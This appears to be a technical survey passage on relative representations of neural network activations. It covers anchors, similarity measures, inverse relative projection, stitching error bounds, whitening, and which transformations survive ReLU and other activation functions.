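A linear readout takes the inner product of an activation x with a weight vector w and adds a constant β, the *bias*. The last layer of a classifier has one such readout for each class, and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose w is a weighted sum of the anchor activations,

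w = c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K.

Then

w·x + β = c₁(a₁·x) + … + c_K(a_K·x) + β.

The right-hand side depends on x only through its inner products with the anchors. A decoder that weights those inner products by the c's therefore gives exactly the original output. In the running example, the rule's weights (1, −1) equal a − b, so x scores 4 − 3 = 1. If the encoder's output rotates by 90 degrees, the inner products are still 4 and 3, so the new decoder still outputs 1, while the original readout gives −3 − 4 = −7.

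The anchors have to span the directions the activations occupy. In d dimensions, any d linearly independent anchors can be combined to form any w. Fewer are enough if the activations lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, because any part of w perpendicular to every activation adds nothing to the score. If a is the only anchor, (4, 3) and (4, 5) both have an inner product of 4 with it, even though the rule gives yes for one and no for the other.

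A trained readout can be a weighted sum of activations without anyone having planned it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for last layers trained with a penalty λ|w|² on the size of the weights. Let Lᵢ be the loss on training example i, sᵢ its score and xᵢ its activation. Once training has settled, the gradient with respect to w is zero:

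(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ) xᵢ + 2λw = 0.

Solving for w gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢ.

The training examples now serve as anchors, and the largest weights go to the examples where a small change in the scores would change the loss most. As a check, Yeh and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and refitted its last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's own outputs. The class probabilities they computed from the weighted sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's, on both training and test images.

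Ordinary training may not produce this form, as *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) and *PARIS* (2025) point out. If the encoder is frozen, each training step on the last layer adds only multiples of training activations to w. Any part of the random starting weights that is orthogonal to every training activation stays in w unless a penalty shrinks it. That part has no effect on the training examples but may affect new ones.

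The result also concerns sufficiency, not use, since the network still stores w itself.

### What cosine removes

The inner product of x with an anchor is |x| |a_k| cos(x, a_k). The anchors' lengths are constants that a decoder can absorb into its weights, so

w·x = |x| (c₁|a₁| cos(x, a₁) + … + c_K|a_K| cos(x, a_K)).

Cosines therefore lack only the factor |x|. If the readouts have no bias, |x| multiplies every class's score equally, so dividing by it doesn't change which class scores highest. It can change the confidence, though. If |x| is 5, scores of 4 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.6, and the softmax probability of the winning class falls from 73 to 55 per cent.

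The argument fails if the classifier has a bias. Suppose the two classes' scores are the two coordinates, and the second class gets a bias of 0.5. The activation (4, 3) then scores 4 for the first class and 3.5 for the second, so it is assigned to the first class. The activation (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and 1.1, so it is assigned to the second. The two activations have identical cosines with every anchor, so no decoder that receives only cosines can classify both correctly.

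Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, argue that rescaling an activation only changes a classifier's confidence. Their formula leaves the bias unscaled, so the argument is exact only when the bias is zero. They also report a rescaling experiment on RoBERTa as evidence.

Shen and Dong (2025), in *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks*, prove a version that doesn't require a linear decoder. As anchors fill the region of the activations more densely, inner products or distances to them preserve all the information the activation contains about the answer. Cosines do this only if the activation's length adds no information about the answer beyond what its direction provides. Otherwise, appending |x| to the list of cosines restores the missing information. For inner products, d independent anchors already determine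 x, so dense anchors are far more than necessary. The theorem also doesn't show how hard it is to train a decoder that extracts the answer.

### Recovering the points from the table

A full table of inner products determines the cloud of points, apart from a rotation or reflection. Here is the table for the running example.

| | x | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| a | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 1 |

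We can rebuild the points starting with x. Its length is √25 = 5, and since the table contains no information about orientation, we can place it at (5, 0). The inner product of a with x is 4, so the first coordinate of a must be 4/5 = 0.8. Since a has length 1, its second coordinate is 0.6 or −0.6. If we choose −0.6, b must be (0.6, 0.8) to have an inner product of 3 with x and 0 with a. The result is the original cloud turned clockwise by about 37 degrees. Choosing 0.6 instead would have given its mirror image.

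*Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) describes the general procedure. It factors the table as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the table's eigenvectors and Λ contains its eigenvalues, and takes the columns of Λ^(1/2)Uᵀ as the points. The eigenvalues of the table above are 26, 1 and 0, so two dimensions are enough. Distances work too, but they also leave the cloud's position open. The paper applies the procedure to train times between five Swiss cities, and the output closely matched the real map after it was rotated and rescaled.

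A table of inner products determines a configuration of points up to rotation and reflection. Suppose the points x₁, …, x_n and y₁, …, y_n have the same table. The squared length of a weighted sum Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), which depends only on the weights and the table, so the same weighted sum of the y's has the same length. Sending each xᵢ to yᵢ therefore defines a linear map that preserves all lengths, which makes it orthogonal.

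Relative representations contain only the anchor columns of the inner-product table, but with d linearly independent anchors, these columns determine the rest. If r and r′ are the lists of inner products between two inputs and the anchors, and H is the table of inner products between anchors, the inner product of the two inputs' activations is rᵀH⁻¹r′. A decoder trained from scratch can therefore get everything about the cloud of activations except its orientation, and a new decoder can be trained with any orientation. A frozen decoder needs the original orientation, which the second network's anchor activations can supply.

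### From relative coordinates back to absolute ones

Maiorca and colleagues use this fact to pass one network's representations to another network's pretrained decoder without fitting a map between the two. Their method, *inverse relative projection*, has four steps.

1. Centre the first encoder's activations and scale each to length 1.
2. Compute each input's list r of cosines to the first network's anchors.
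3. Find the vector u whose inner products with the second network's anchors equal r.
4. Undo the centring and scaling, using the second network's anchors to estimate the mean and the typical length.

If the rows of A are the second network's anchors, scaled to length 1, step 3 solves Au = r, so u = A⁻¹r. In the example, r = (0.8, 0.6). If the second network's anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then u = (−0.6, 0.8), which is the direction of that network's own activation (−3, 4). The original length is lost, so step 4 substitutes a typical one. This is a reasonable guess because Maiorca and colleagues find that the lengths within each of their image encoders cluster around a single average.

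Fitting a map requires both networks' anchor activations together. Here, each network needs only its own anchors to convert to and from the shared list, but the method depends more heavily on the similarities matching. Suppose the second coordinate of every activation is tripled in the second network, so its anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 3) and its activation for x is (4, 9). A linear map fitted to the anchors recovers (4, 9) exactly. Solving for the vector whose inner products with the anchors are 4 and 3 gives (4, 1), which divides the second coordinate by 3 instead of multiplying it by 3. Scaling the anchors to length 1 reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

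Nearly parallel anchors cause a different problem by magnifying small errors in the cosines. Suppose the anchors are (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), about 6 degrees apart, and the correct u is (0.8, 0.6). The cosines should be 0.8 and 0.856. If the first network gives 0.876 for the second cosine, the equations yield a second coordinate of 0.8 instead of 0.6, so an error of 0.02 has grown to 0.2. With anchors at right angles, it would have stayed at 0.02. The *condition number* of A measures how much the inversion can magnify relative errors. Randomly chosen anchors often give A a high condition number because real activations tend to lie in a small part of the space.

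Maiorca and colleagues therefore prune the anchors. They repeatedly add the anchor least parallel to those already chosen, treating opposite directions as parallel, and stop when every remaining anchor is too nearly parallel to a chosen one. If this leaves fewer anchors than dimensions, the pseudoinverse recovers only the part of the activation within their span. To compensate, they repeat the pruning from different random starts and average the reconstructed activations. On the TREC question data, accuracy was highest with few anchors and a low condition number.

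The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of frozen encoders combined with classifiers trained for other encoders. The experiments used five image encoders and four language models.

| Data set | Own encoder | Inverse relative projection | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97 | 88 | 10 |
| Fashion MNIST | 91 | 82 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 92 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse classes | 88 | 72 | 5 |
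| CIFAR-100, fine classes | 82 | 62 | 1 |
| TREC | 87 | 73 | 22 |
| N24News (news topics) | 70 | 55 | 5 |

On MNIST and fine-grained CIFAR-100, these scores are far above those of the relative decoders in Moschella's thesis. The comparison is rough because the encoders differ, but both methods receive only cosines from the first network. The higher scores suggest that those cosines contained much more usable information than the relative decoders extracted.

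In a test on translated sentences, activations converted from a Spanish encoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the English encoder's activations for the same sentences. This result is less informative than it looks, because different English sentences already had an average similarity of 0.93 to one another.

### A bound on the stitching error

When the similarities don't match exactly, one would like to know how much damage the mismatch can do. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove an upper limit for linear stitching maps. As before, F is the front network's early layers, E the end network's early layers, and G the end network's later layers. The theorem measures error as the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer. It also assumes that G is *κ-Lipschitz*, meaning that it never magnifies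 a distance by more than a factor κ:

|G(z) − G(z′)| ≤ κ|z − z′|.

Let R be the end network's own error, and let D be the average squared mismatch that remains after the best linear direct matching:

D = min over T of the average of |T F(x) − E(x)|².

Then the best linear stitch has an error of at most

R + κ²D + 2κ√(DR) = (√R + κ√D)².

The proof uses the direct-matching map. Its output differs from the end network's activation by a root-mean-square distance of √D. G magnifies this difference by at most a factor of κ, and the end network's own error adds to this.

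D measures a misalignment between the two networks' inner-product tables. The eigenvectors of a table are patterns across the inputs, and the eigenvalues are their strengths. If ηⱼ is the strength of the end network's pattern j (after dividing the table by the number of inputs), and pⱼ is the share of that pattern that the front network's patterns can reproduce, then

D = Σⱼ ηⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

D doesn't depend on the strengths of the front network's patterns, because a linear map can amplify a weak pattern. It is therefore zero for the cloud with the tripled coordinate, even though the two tables differ. CKA would fall below 1 because it weights the patterns by their strengths in both networks.

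The bound also holds when the later layers are nonlinear, but it loosens as κ, the largest factor by which those layers can stretch a distance, grows. With R = 0.04, D = 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. With κ = 10, the bound rises to (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44, which is useless if the correct answers are 0 or 1, since always answering one half gives an error of 0.25. Ten layers that can each at most double a distance could together have a κ as high as 1,024.

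Insulla and colleagues show that if G is linear, the stitching error equals the front network's own error. The end network then has no effect on the result, much as the birdsong classifier had none when only its last layer remained.

A good stitch doesn't imply a small D. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two networks can support the same task while discarding different irrelevant details. For cross-entropy, they also replace the bound with an equality. The loss added by the best available map equals the usable information about the label that the end network's activation provides beyond the front network's. But they define "usable" relative to the frozen later layers and the allowed maps, so calculating this quantity requires fitting the stitch, and it can't be predicted from the similarity tables alone.

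### What an average can hide

D is an average over inputs. If one input in a thousand has a squared mismatch of 10 and the rest match perfectly, D is only 0.01. The stitched model could fail badly on that rare input without violating the bound. The average also covers only the kind of data used to compute it. If two cues, such as colour and digit, always agree in that data, they can hide a difference between the networks.

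Similarity scores also average over tasks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider tasks that assign a target number to each input in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. For each task, they fit the best linear readout to each network, with a penalty on large weights, and measure the two readouts' agreement by the inner product of their outputs. This agreement equals CKA when it is averaged over random, uncorrelated targets and normalised.

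Two networks with a high CKA can therefore still disagree completely on some tasks. Suppose each network has eleven independent patterns of equal strength, and they share ten of them. Their CKA is 10/11, or about 0.91. On a task whose targets follow the first network's unshared pattern, its readout succeeds and the other network's readout outputs zero. If the unshared patterns have only a tenth of the strength of the others, CKA rises to 0.999, yet a readout with larger weights can still use them. Harvey and colleagues give a separate formula for computing the worst-case agreement from the same two tables. Maiorca also cites evidence that CKA is sensitive to which subset of the data goes into the tables.

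## Choosing the anchors and the similarity measure

A relative representation depends on the anchors and the similarity measure as well as on the encoder. When a swap fails, the two encoders may arrange their inputs differently, or a poor choice of anchors or measure may have hidden a structure they share.

### How a poor choice hides shared structure

With too few anchors, the list of similarities leaves out part of the activation. Maiorca describes a swap between two pretrained image encoders on CIFAR-100 that reached 24 per cent accuracy with 10 anchors and 80 per cent with 1,280, using a single similarity measure. Someone who tried only 10 anchors might have concluded that the encoders have little in common. Anchors also have to cover the data, so Maiorca advises drawing them from every class in a classification task.

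Redundant anchors may cause no problems until the decoder is paired with a different encoder. If two anchors are nearly parallel, an input's cosines with them differ only slightly, and the decoder has to multiply that difference by a large factor to use it. This also magnifies any error in the other encoder's cosines. Inverse relative projection has the same weakness, but here the decoder works well with its own encoder, so the failure looks like a disagreement between encoders.

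Clouds that are off-centre in different ways also give mismatched cosines. Subtracting each cloud's mean fixes this but doesn't correct for unequal spread. Svendsen and colleagues deliberately created unequal spread by training four autoencoders on MNIST digits in a way that stretched the activations into long, thin clouds. They then gave one network's relative decoder the activations of another. The decoder produced unrecognisable images with random anchors and cosine similarity, but with learned anchors and a measure that corrects for uneven spread, it produced digits nearly identical to those from an ordinary autoencoder. The encoders were the same in both tests, so they must have shared enough structure even when the first test failed.

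Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it can also merge groups of inputs that a decoder needs to separate. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Relative Representations* with three clusters, two of which become indistinguishable because their centres lie on one line through the origin. The decoder then fails even with its own encoder.

Finally, directions are unreliable near the origin. Moving an activation of length 5 sideways by 0.1 turns it by about 1 degree, but the same movement turns an activation of length 0.2 by about 27 degrees. If the short activation belongs to an anchor, the error affects that anchor's entry in every input's list of similarities.

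### Anchors as mixtures of data points

Svendsen and colleagues address most of these problems together. They use the whitened inner product, (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the encoder's activations. Unlike cosine similarity, it keeps information about length, measured relative to the spread of the activations.

Their anchors are weighted averages of many inputs. Let x₁, …, x_K be one encoder's activations for a *support set* of K inputs that all the encoders can process. Anchor r is

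a_r = P_r1 x₁ + … + P_rK x_K,

with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Every encoder applies the same weights to its own activations, so the anchors correspond across encoders even though no single input produces them.

This construction fits the measure well. If a second encoder's activations are Axᵢ + c, its anchor is

Σᵢ P_ri(Axᵢ + c) = Aa_r + c,

because the weights add up to 1. The anchor undergoes the same affine change as the data, and the whitened inner product cancels that change. Averaging also reduces errors peculiar to individual inputs. If the errors are independent and the weights equal, an average of 100 activations has a tenth of the error of a single one.

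The weights are trained to reduce three penalties. The first is large when activations lie far from their nearby anchors, the second when anchors point in similar directions after whitening, and the third when an anchor's whitened length differs from 1. A second version adds a contrastive loss, which is lower when different encoders give similar lists for the same input and dissimilar lists for different inputs. The test encoder is not used to train the weights, but it must process the support set, and μ and Σ are computed from its activations.

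The main test used four pretrained image encoders, the 20 coarse classes of CIFAR-100 and 300 anchors. With random anchors and cosine similarity, a classifier trained on RexNet's relative representations scored 77.7 when tested on those of ViT-B, a vision transformer. With learned anchors and the whitened measure, the score rose to 91.6, compared with 93.2 for a classifier trained on ViT-B's absolute coordinates.

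The table gives weighted F1 scores in per cent for each encoder. "Swapped" is the average score of the three classifiers trained on the other encoders, and "learned" is the version with the contrastive loss.

| Encoder | Own, absolute | Own, cosine | Swapped, cosine | Own, learned | Swapped, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 90.3 | 87.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 88.1 |
| RexNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 80.9 | 78.4 |
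| ViT-B | 93.2 | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| ViT-R50 | 91.5 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| Mean | 89.2 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 88.6 | 87.0 |

The re-encoding loss falls from 2.7 points to 0.6, and the swapping loss falls from 14.3 points to 1.6, so most of the apparent disagreement between these encoders came from the encoding. RexNet no longer stands out when its classifier receives another encoder's output.

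The cross-language test used product reviews in German, English, Spanish, French and Chinese, with a separately pretrained BERT model for each language. Across all 20 pairings of one language's classifier with another's encoder, the average F1 score for telling good reviews from bad rose from 74.3 with random anchors and cosine similarity to 88.5 with the new method. Classifiers using absolute coordinates in their own language averaged 90.7. The largest gain was for French reviews with a German classifier, from 67.4 to 92.2.

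Svendsen and colleagues also compared four small language models: GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B. They generated 3,300 English sentences from templates and represented each by the model's activation at its last token. For each test sentence, they took one model's relative representation and searched for the nearest one from another model. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the nearest match was the same sentence in 1.7 per cent of cases, averaged over the 12 ordered pairs of models, compared with 90.1 per cent with the new method.

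These models look almost unrelated if we consider only the cosine result. But this test involves no decoder, so it is evidence that the models share structure, not that a decoder can use that structure. The test also uses template sentences, which are much less varied than ordinary text.

### What the anchors and the measure each contribute

The method seems to need both learned anchors and the whitened similarity measure. Svendsen and colleagues found that learned anchors performed about the same as random ones under cosine similarity. Using the whitened measure with random anchors made it easier to find the same input in another encoder, but classification was often worse than with cosine, so invariance to affine maps isn't enough if the anchors are poor.

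Svendsen and colleagues suggest that some random anchors lie close to the origin, where the whitened measure gives small, noisy values. This may not be the main reason, because exact whitening makes the average squared length of an activation equal to the number of dimensions, so in a space of several hundred dimensions few activations should be near the origin. Another possible reason is that whitening enlarges the directions in which activations vary little, and that these contain mostly noise. A single data point used as an anchor would include this noise, whereas averaging many points would cancel much of it.

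The learned anchors also need far more parallel data. Three hundred random anchors require 300 shared inputs, but the accuracy of the learned anchors on CIFAR-100 didn't level off until the support set reached about 5,000 to 10,000 images, or 5 to 15 per dimension. That many pairs would usually be enough to fit an affine stitching map directly. Svendsen and colleagues compare their method only with random anchors and cosine similarity, so their results don't show whether it is better than such a map.

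Kim, Hong and Park (2026), in *ReLATE*, go further and make every anchor a free vector, with separate sets for images and text. They freeze both encoders and train the anchors on image-caption pairs, so that each image's list of cosines is similar to its caption's. Given the same amount of paired data, this outperformed the other methods they tested on all 13 general benchmarks, by up to 13.5 points in retrieval. But the anchors no longer correspond to any input. The cosines of a normalised activation with a set of trained vectors are the output of a trained linear layer, so the method is closer to a fitted map than to a comparison with reference examples.

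### Distances through the decoder

In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) replace cosine similarity with distance along the surface on which the data lie. On a globe, this is the length of the route between two cities over the ground rather than through a straight tunnel. They measure this distance by how much a decoder's output changes along the path.

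The exact shortest route is expensive to compute, so they take the straight line from the activation z to the anchor a, divide it at points γ₀, γ₁, …, γ_N, and pass each point through the decoder D. The approximate distance is

|D(γ₁) − D(γ₀)| + … + |D(γ_N) − D(γ_{N−1})|.

In the running example, if the decoder simply outputs the activation, the distance from x = (4, 3) to a = (1, 0) is 4.24. If a second network triples the second coordinate and its decoder divides it by three, the outputs along the line are unchanged, so the distance is still 4.24. The same holds for any invertible affine change that the decoder undoes. The length of the exact shortest route would also stay the same under curved distortions, but the straight-line distance may change, because a straight line in one network may correspond to a curve in the other. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the straight-line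 approximation ranked distances almost exactly as the shortest routes did.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on pairs of autoencoders using only five anchors. They used the relative representations to match 10,000 test images between the two networks. They then fitted a linear map to the matched activations and fed its output to the second network's original decoder. The reconstructions they show are almost perfect, whereas cosine similarity and maps fitted to the five anchors alone gave poor images.

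The two decoders may explain much of this impressive result. A good autoencoder nearly reproduces its input, so both networks turn the two ends of each line into nearly the same pair of images. Pixel distances between those images would also agree across networks, even if the networks' activations had little in common. Comparing the method with pixel distances would show how much the activations add.

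For pretrained image encoders, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on each encoder and measured distances in the classifier's output scores. On CIFAR-100, this method gave an average accuracy of 87.4 per cent over pairs of encoders, compared with 77.5 per cent for cosine similarity. On ImageNet, cosine similarity was better, at 54.9 per cent compared with 50.1 per cent.

These distances also contain class information from the labels, so a successful swap with this measure supports a claim about the activations and the trained classifier together, not about the activations alone. On CIFAR-10, classification was more accurate with the new measure than with cosine, but finding the same photograph in another encoder was less accurate, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.05 compared with 0.13. The new measure seems to emphasize differences between classes and suppress differences within them.

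### Combining and normalising

No single measure works best for every pair of networks, so Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2024) use several at once in *From Bricks to Bridges*. They compute four lists of similarities to the same anchors, Maiorca explains, using cosine, Euclidean distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and the largest of those differences. A small trained layer processes each list, and the decoder receives the sum of the layers' outputs. When they swapped separately trained networks on the Cora citation graph, accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 53 for the best single measure. Gains on images and text were smaller.

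The combination can also do worse than a single measure. With a RexNet encoder and a vision transformer's decoder on CIFAR-100, cosine alone reached 50 per cent and the combination 45. This can happen because the combined list is only certain to stay the same under changes that affect none of the four measures, such as reordering the coordinates. The trained layers learn how to weight the measures from the first encoder only, so they may rely on measures that the second doesn't match.

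A variant that combines the lists through an attention layer scored 17 per cent on the same pair, but retraining only the attention weights after the swap raised the score to 75 per cent. Retraining means this is no longer zero-shot stitching, but the improvement shows that the second encoder's lists contained the necessary information.

García-Castellanos and colleagues keep cosine similarity but first shift and rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cosines are then invariant to shifts, to reordering the coordinates and to stretching each coordinate by its own positive factor, but no longer to general rotations. For example, normalising a cloud of points with a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other makes it round. If we first rotate the cloud by 45 degrees, both coordinates have the same standard deviation, so normalising leaves it elongated.

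García-Castellanos and colleagues argue that the exchange is worthwhile in high dimensions, because reordering a random vector's coordinates can closely approximate any rotation of it. But this doesn't restore the lost invariance, because the right order differs from vector to vector, and reordering preserves the cosine between an input and an anchor only if both are reordered in the same way.

They tested the method by predicting star ratings from English and French reviews, using 1 per cent of the Amazon data. When an English decoder received French activations, the F1 score rose from 31 with ordinary relative representations to 50 with normalisation. Ordinary relative representations scored only 23.5 even on English reviews with the English decoder, compared with 58 for absolute coordinates and 60 after normalisation. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the decoder trainable.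 With normalisation, the English decoder did almost as well on French reviews as a decoder trained on French.

They also added *topological densification*, a training penalty that gathers each class's activations into a tight cluster. It finds the shortest set of links that connects them, then penalises links whose lengths differ from a chosen value. The penalty lowered performance when applied only before or only after the conversion to cosines. Applying it at both points raised the F1 score for French activations with the English decoder from 50.1 to 50.9, but this difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

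### Growing an anchor set

Sometimes too few pairs of parallel anchors are known. Maiorca describes a method by Cannistraci and colleagues that expands 15 known pairs to 300. All 300 anchors are known in one network, and the 285 missing counterparts in the other start as random vectors. At each step, the method computes relative representations in both networks, estimates which inputs correspond, and adjusts the missing anchors to make the representations of matched inputs more alike. Finally, it replaces each adjusted vector with the nearest real input.

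From FastText to Word2Vec word vectors, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.11 with the 15 original pairs and 0.99 after expansion. It was 0.94 with 300 true pairs, so the estimated anchors did better than correct ones. The method directly rewards agreement between the two sets of lists, so the higher score doesn't mean that its pairs are better translations. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the expanded set did about as well as true pairs or slightly worse, and neither did well. Only the anchors changed between the 15-anchor score and the final one, so a higher final score doesn't show that the networks became more similar.

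### Shared up to an affine map

A similarity measure that gives better scores often supports a weaker conclusion. A successful swap with the whitened inner product suggests that the encoders match up to an affine map, as a successful affine stitch does, but not that they share angles or distances.

It doesn't show that their angles differ, either. Learned anchors and whitening may help partly by reducing noise, as a fitted rotation probably does when it outperforms cosine-based relative representations.

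With enough anchors, the difference between similarities and absolute coordinates nearly disappears. The full list of whitened inner products is

r = W(x − μ),

where row k of W is (a_k − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹. This is an affine function of the activation. If W has as many independent rows as the activation has dimensions, the list determines the activation, as it does with plain inner products. A relative decoder could then begin by undoing W, so its success with its own encoder would be no surprise.

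After the swap, the decoder receives W′(x′ − μ′), computed from the second encoder's activation x′ with that encoder's own anchors, mean and covariance. This has the same form as an affine stitching map, but a formula determines the map and the decoder has learned to use the shared list. The swap is still a real test because it works only if the two lists agree closely enough in the directions the decoder uses.

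In the CIFAR-100 test, 300 anchors were too few to preserve any encoder's full activation. The small re-encoding loss therefore shows that classifying images into 20 coarse classes depends on relatively few directions. A task such as reconstructing the original image might need many more.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, provide more direct evidence about what remains shared after whitening. They reduced the activations of 44 pretrained image and language models to a common number of dimensions, whitened them and fitted one rotation for each pair of models. They then checked whether the step from one input to another, such as from a cat to a dog, points in the same direction in both models.

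For steps between the average activations of whole concepts, the mean cosine between the two models' directions was 0.73 for pairs of image models, 0.91 for pairs of language models and 0.49 for mixed pairs. For steps between individual inputs, the corresponding means were 0.45, 0.73 and 0.30. The mean cosine was near zero for untrained networks, so the agreement results from training.

Shang and colleagues stress that they allow only a rotation, but they apply it to whitened activations. If y = Ax + c, the whitened versions of x and y differ only by a rotation or reflection, so whitening followed by a rotation can undo any invertible affine map. Their evidence supports partial agreement up to an affine map, and the agreement is closer for concepts than for individual inputs.

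They also found that the two models' activations for the same concept were less alike than the steps between concepts, with a cosine of 0.41 for image models. But they added each model's mean back before this comparison, and the mean cancels out of the steps, which are differences between activations. Some of the gap may therefore be another effect of not centring the activations.

### A procedure for choosing

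The following order makes it easier to tell a poor encoding from a real difference between networks.

1. Decide which claim to test. Use cosine on centred activations for shared angles, Euclidean distance for shared distances, and the whitened inner product for agreement up to an affine map. If you try several measures, report all the results.
2. Draw anchors from every class or region of the data, and check that both encoders can represent them sensibly. Increase their number until the score stops rising.
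3. Test for redundancy by computing the condition number of the anchor matrix. Remove nearly parallel anchors, and any that lie very close to the origin after centring.
4. Train the relative decoder and measure the re-encoding loss. If it is large, add anchors or restore the activation's length before interpreting any swap.
5. Measure the swapping loss on fresh inputs. Then fit a rotation and an affine map between the same encoders with the same pairs. If the rotation works but cosine fails, suspect the anchors or the decoder. If only the affine map works, try the whitened measure.
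6. Before whitening, collect many more activations than there are dimensions, or the covariance will be unreliable. For learned anchors, allow at least 5 to 15 shared inputs per dimension and keep the test encoder out of the training.
7. Repeat the swap with an untrained encoder, as in a stitching experiment.
8. Conclude that two encoders differ only if good anchors, a suitable measure and the fitted maps all fail. Even then, they may share a structure that only a nonlinear map can recover.

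## Rotating and rescaling activations inside a network

Swapping encoders tests what two networks share and what a new decoder can do with it. To test what one network's own later layers use, we can change its activations while preserving every similarity between them, then check whether the output changes. An orthogonal map Q, which replaces each activation z with Qz, preserves these similarities. We can then treat the later layers in three ways.

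1. Keep them all frozen and feed them Qz instead of z.
2. Change the next linear layer so that it undoes the rotation, and keep everything else frozen.
3. Retrain them on the rotated activations.

Only the version with frozen weights tests how the network uses its activations. Most layers will fail this test, as the fixed rule in the running example did, because their weights don't rotate with the activations.

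One operation in transformers does depend only on similarities. Attention scores how much one token draws on another by taking the inner product of a "query" vector from the first and a "key" vector from the second. Rotating all queries and keys in the same way just before this step leaves every score unchanged. But these scores measure similarities between tokens within one input, not between inputs. Attention then averages a third set of vectors, the "values", and passes the result to a layer with fixed weights, so rotating the values changes the output.

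The corrected version rotates the next layer's weights along with the activations. If that layer computes Wz + b and Q is the rotation, replacing W with WQᵀ gives WQᵀQz + b = Wz + b, the original result. Retraining matters when this exact correction isn't possible.

### What a rotation before ReLU destroys

The correction works only if the rotated activation reaches a linear layer unchanged. In many networks it first passes through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The points (4, 3) and (4, 5) rotate to (−3, 4) and (−5, 4), and ReLU turns both into (0, 4). The original rule gives yes for (4, 3) and no for (4, 5), but after ReLU no later layer can distinguish them, however much we retrain it.

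Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which transformations survive such a step. Let σ be an activation function, meaning a simple curve like ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately. It tolerates an invertible matrix A if there is another invertible matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z)

for every z. The next linear layer can then undo B.

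Reordering a layer's units and multiplying each by its own positive number has the same effect before or after ReLU. For example, let A send (p, q) to (q, 2p). Applying A to (−3, 4) gives (4, −6), which ReLU turns into (4, 0). Applying ReLU first gives (0, 4), which A also turns into (4, 0). A negative multiplier would break this equality because it would change which values ReLU sets to zero.

| Activation function | Transformations it tolerates |
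|---|---|
| None (the layer is linear) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering, with a positive factor for each unit |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) | Same as ReLU |
| Sigmoid (squeezes each number into the range 0 to 1) | Reordering only |
| Gaussian bump | Reordering and sign flips |

Suppose an activation function is smooth except at a few points and is neither constant nor linear. Godfrey and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map applied before the activation can be replaced by one applied after it only if the original map does nothing more than reorder units and rescale them separately. For ReLU, the only orthogonal maps that can be replaced in this way are reorderings.

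Unequal scaling, by contrast, changes the similarity structure without changing the network's output, provided the next layer's weights compensate. Tripling the second coordinate turns (4, 3) into (4, 9) and changes which anchor is more similar to x. ReLU leaves (4, 9) unchanged, and a next layer with weights (1, −1/3) still gives 4 − 9/3 = 1. Preserving similarities just before a ReLU is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the network's function. García-Castellanos and colleagues designed their normalised relative representations to address this mismatch.

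### Retraining after a rotation

Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a five-layer convolutional network that was about 87 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. They transformed the channels just before a ReLU, using either a random orthogonal map or a random reordering with random positive scaling. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Over ten repetitions, the orthogonal maps reduced accuracy significantly more, even though they preserved every angle and distance and the scaling did not.

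So the similarity structure just before a ReLU isn't enough for retrained later layers of the same design to recover fully, because retraining can't change the ReLU itself. If we applied the same rotation just after the ReLU, the next linear layer could learn to undo it exactly. The front layers had also learned to put expendable information where the ReLU would remove it, and the rotation put other information there. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the ReLU than about whether individual axes carry meaning.

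### Stitching with reordering and scaling only

If separately trained networks differed only by transformations that commute with ReLU, a stitching map that reorders and rescales channels would be enough to join them. Godfrey and colleagues used task-loss matching to fit such maps to 32 pairs of five-layer networks with an average accuracy of 91.3 per cent. Gradient descent can't search through reorderings directly, so they started with maps that blend channels, pushed these towards reorderings during training, and rounded them to strict reorderings at the end.

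The stitched models lost less than about 10 percentage points at all but one of the ReLU layers. With unrestricted linear maps of the channels, they lost almost nothing. Much of the difference between these networks therefore lies in the order and scale of their units, but the remaining gap suggests that the units don't match one to one. Because the maps were fitted to the task, the result at late layers may partly reflect how easily the classes separate.

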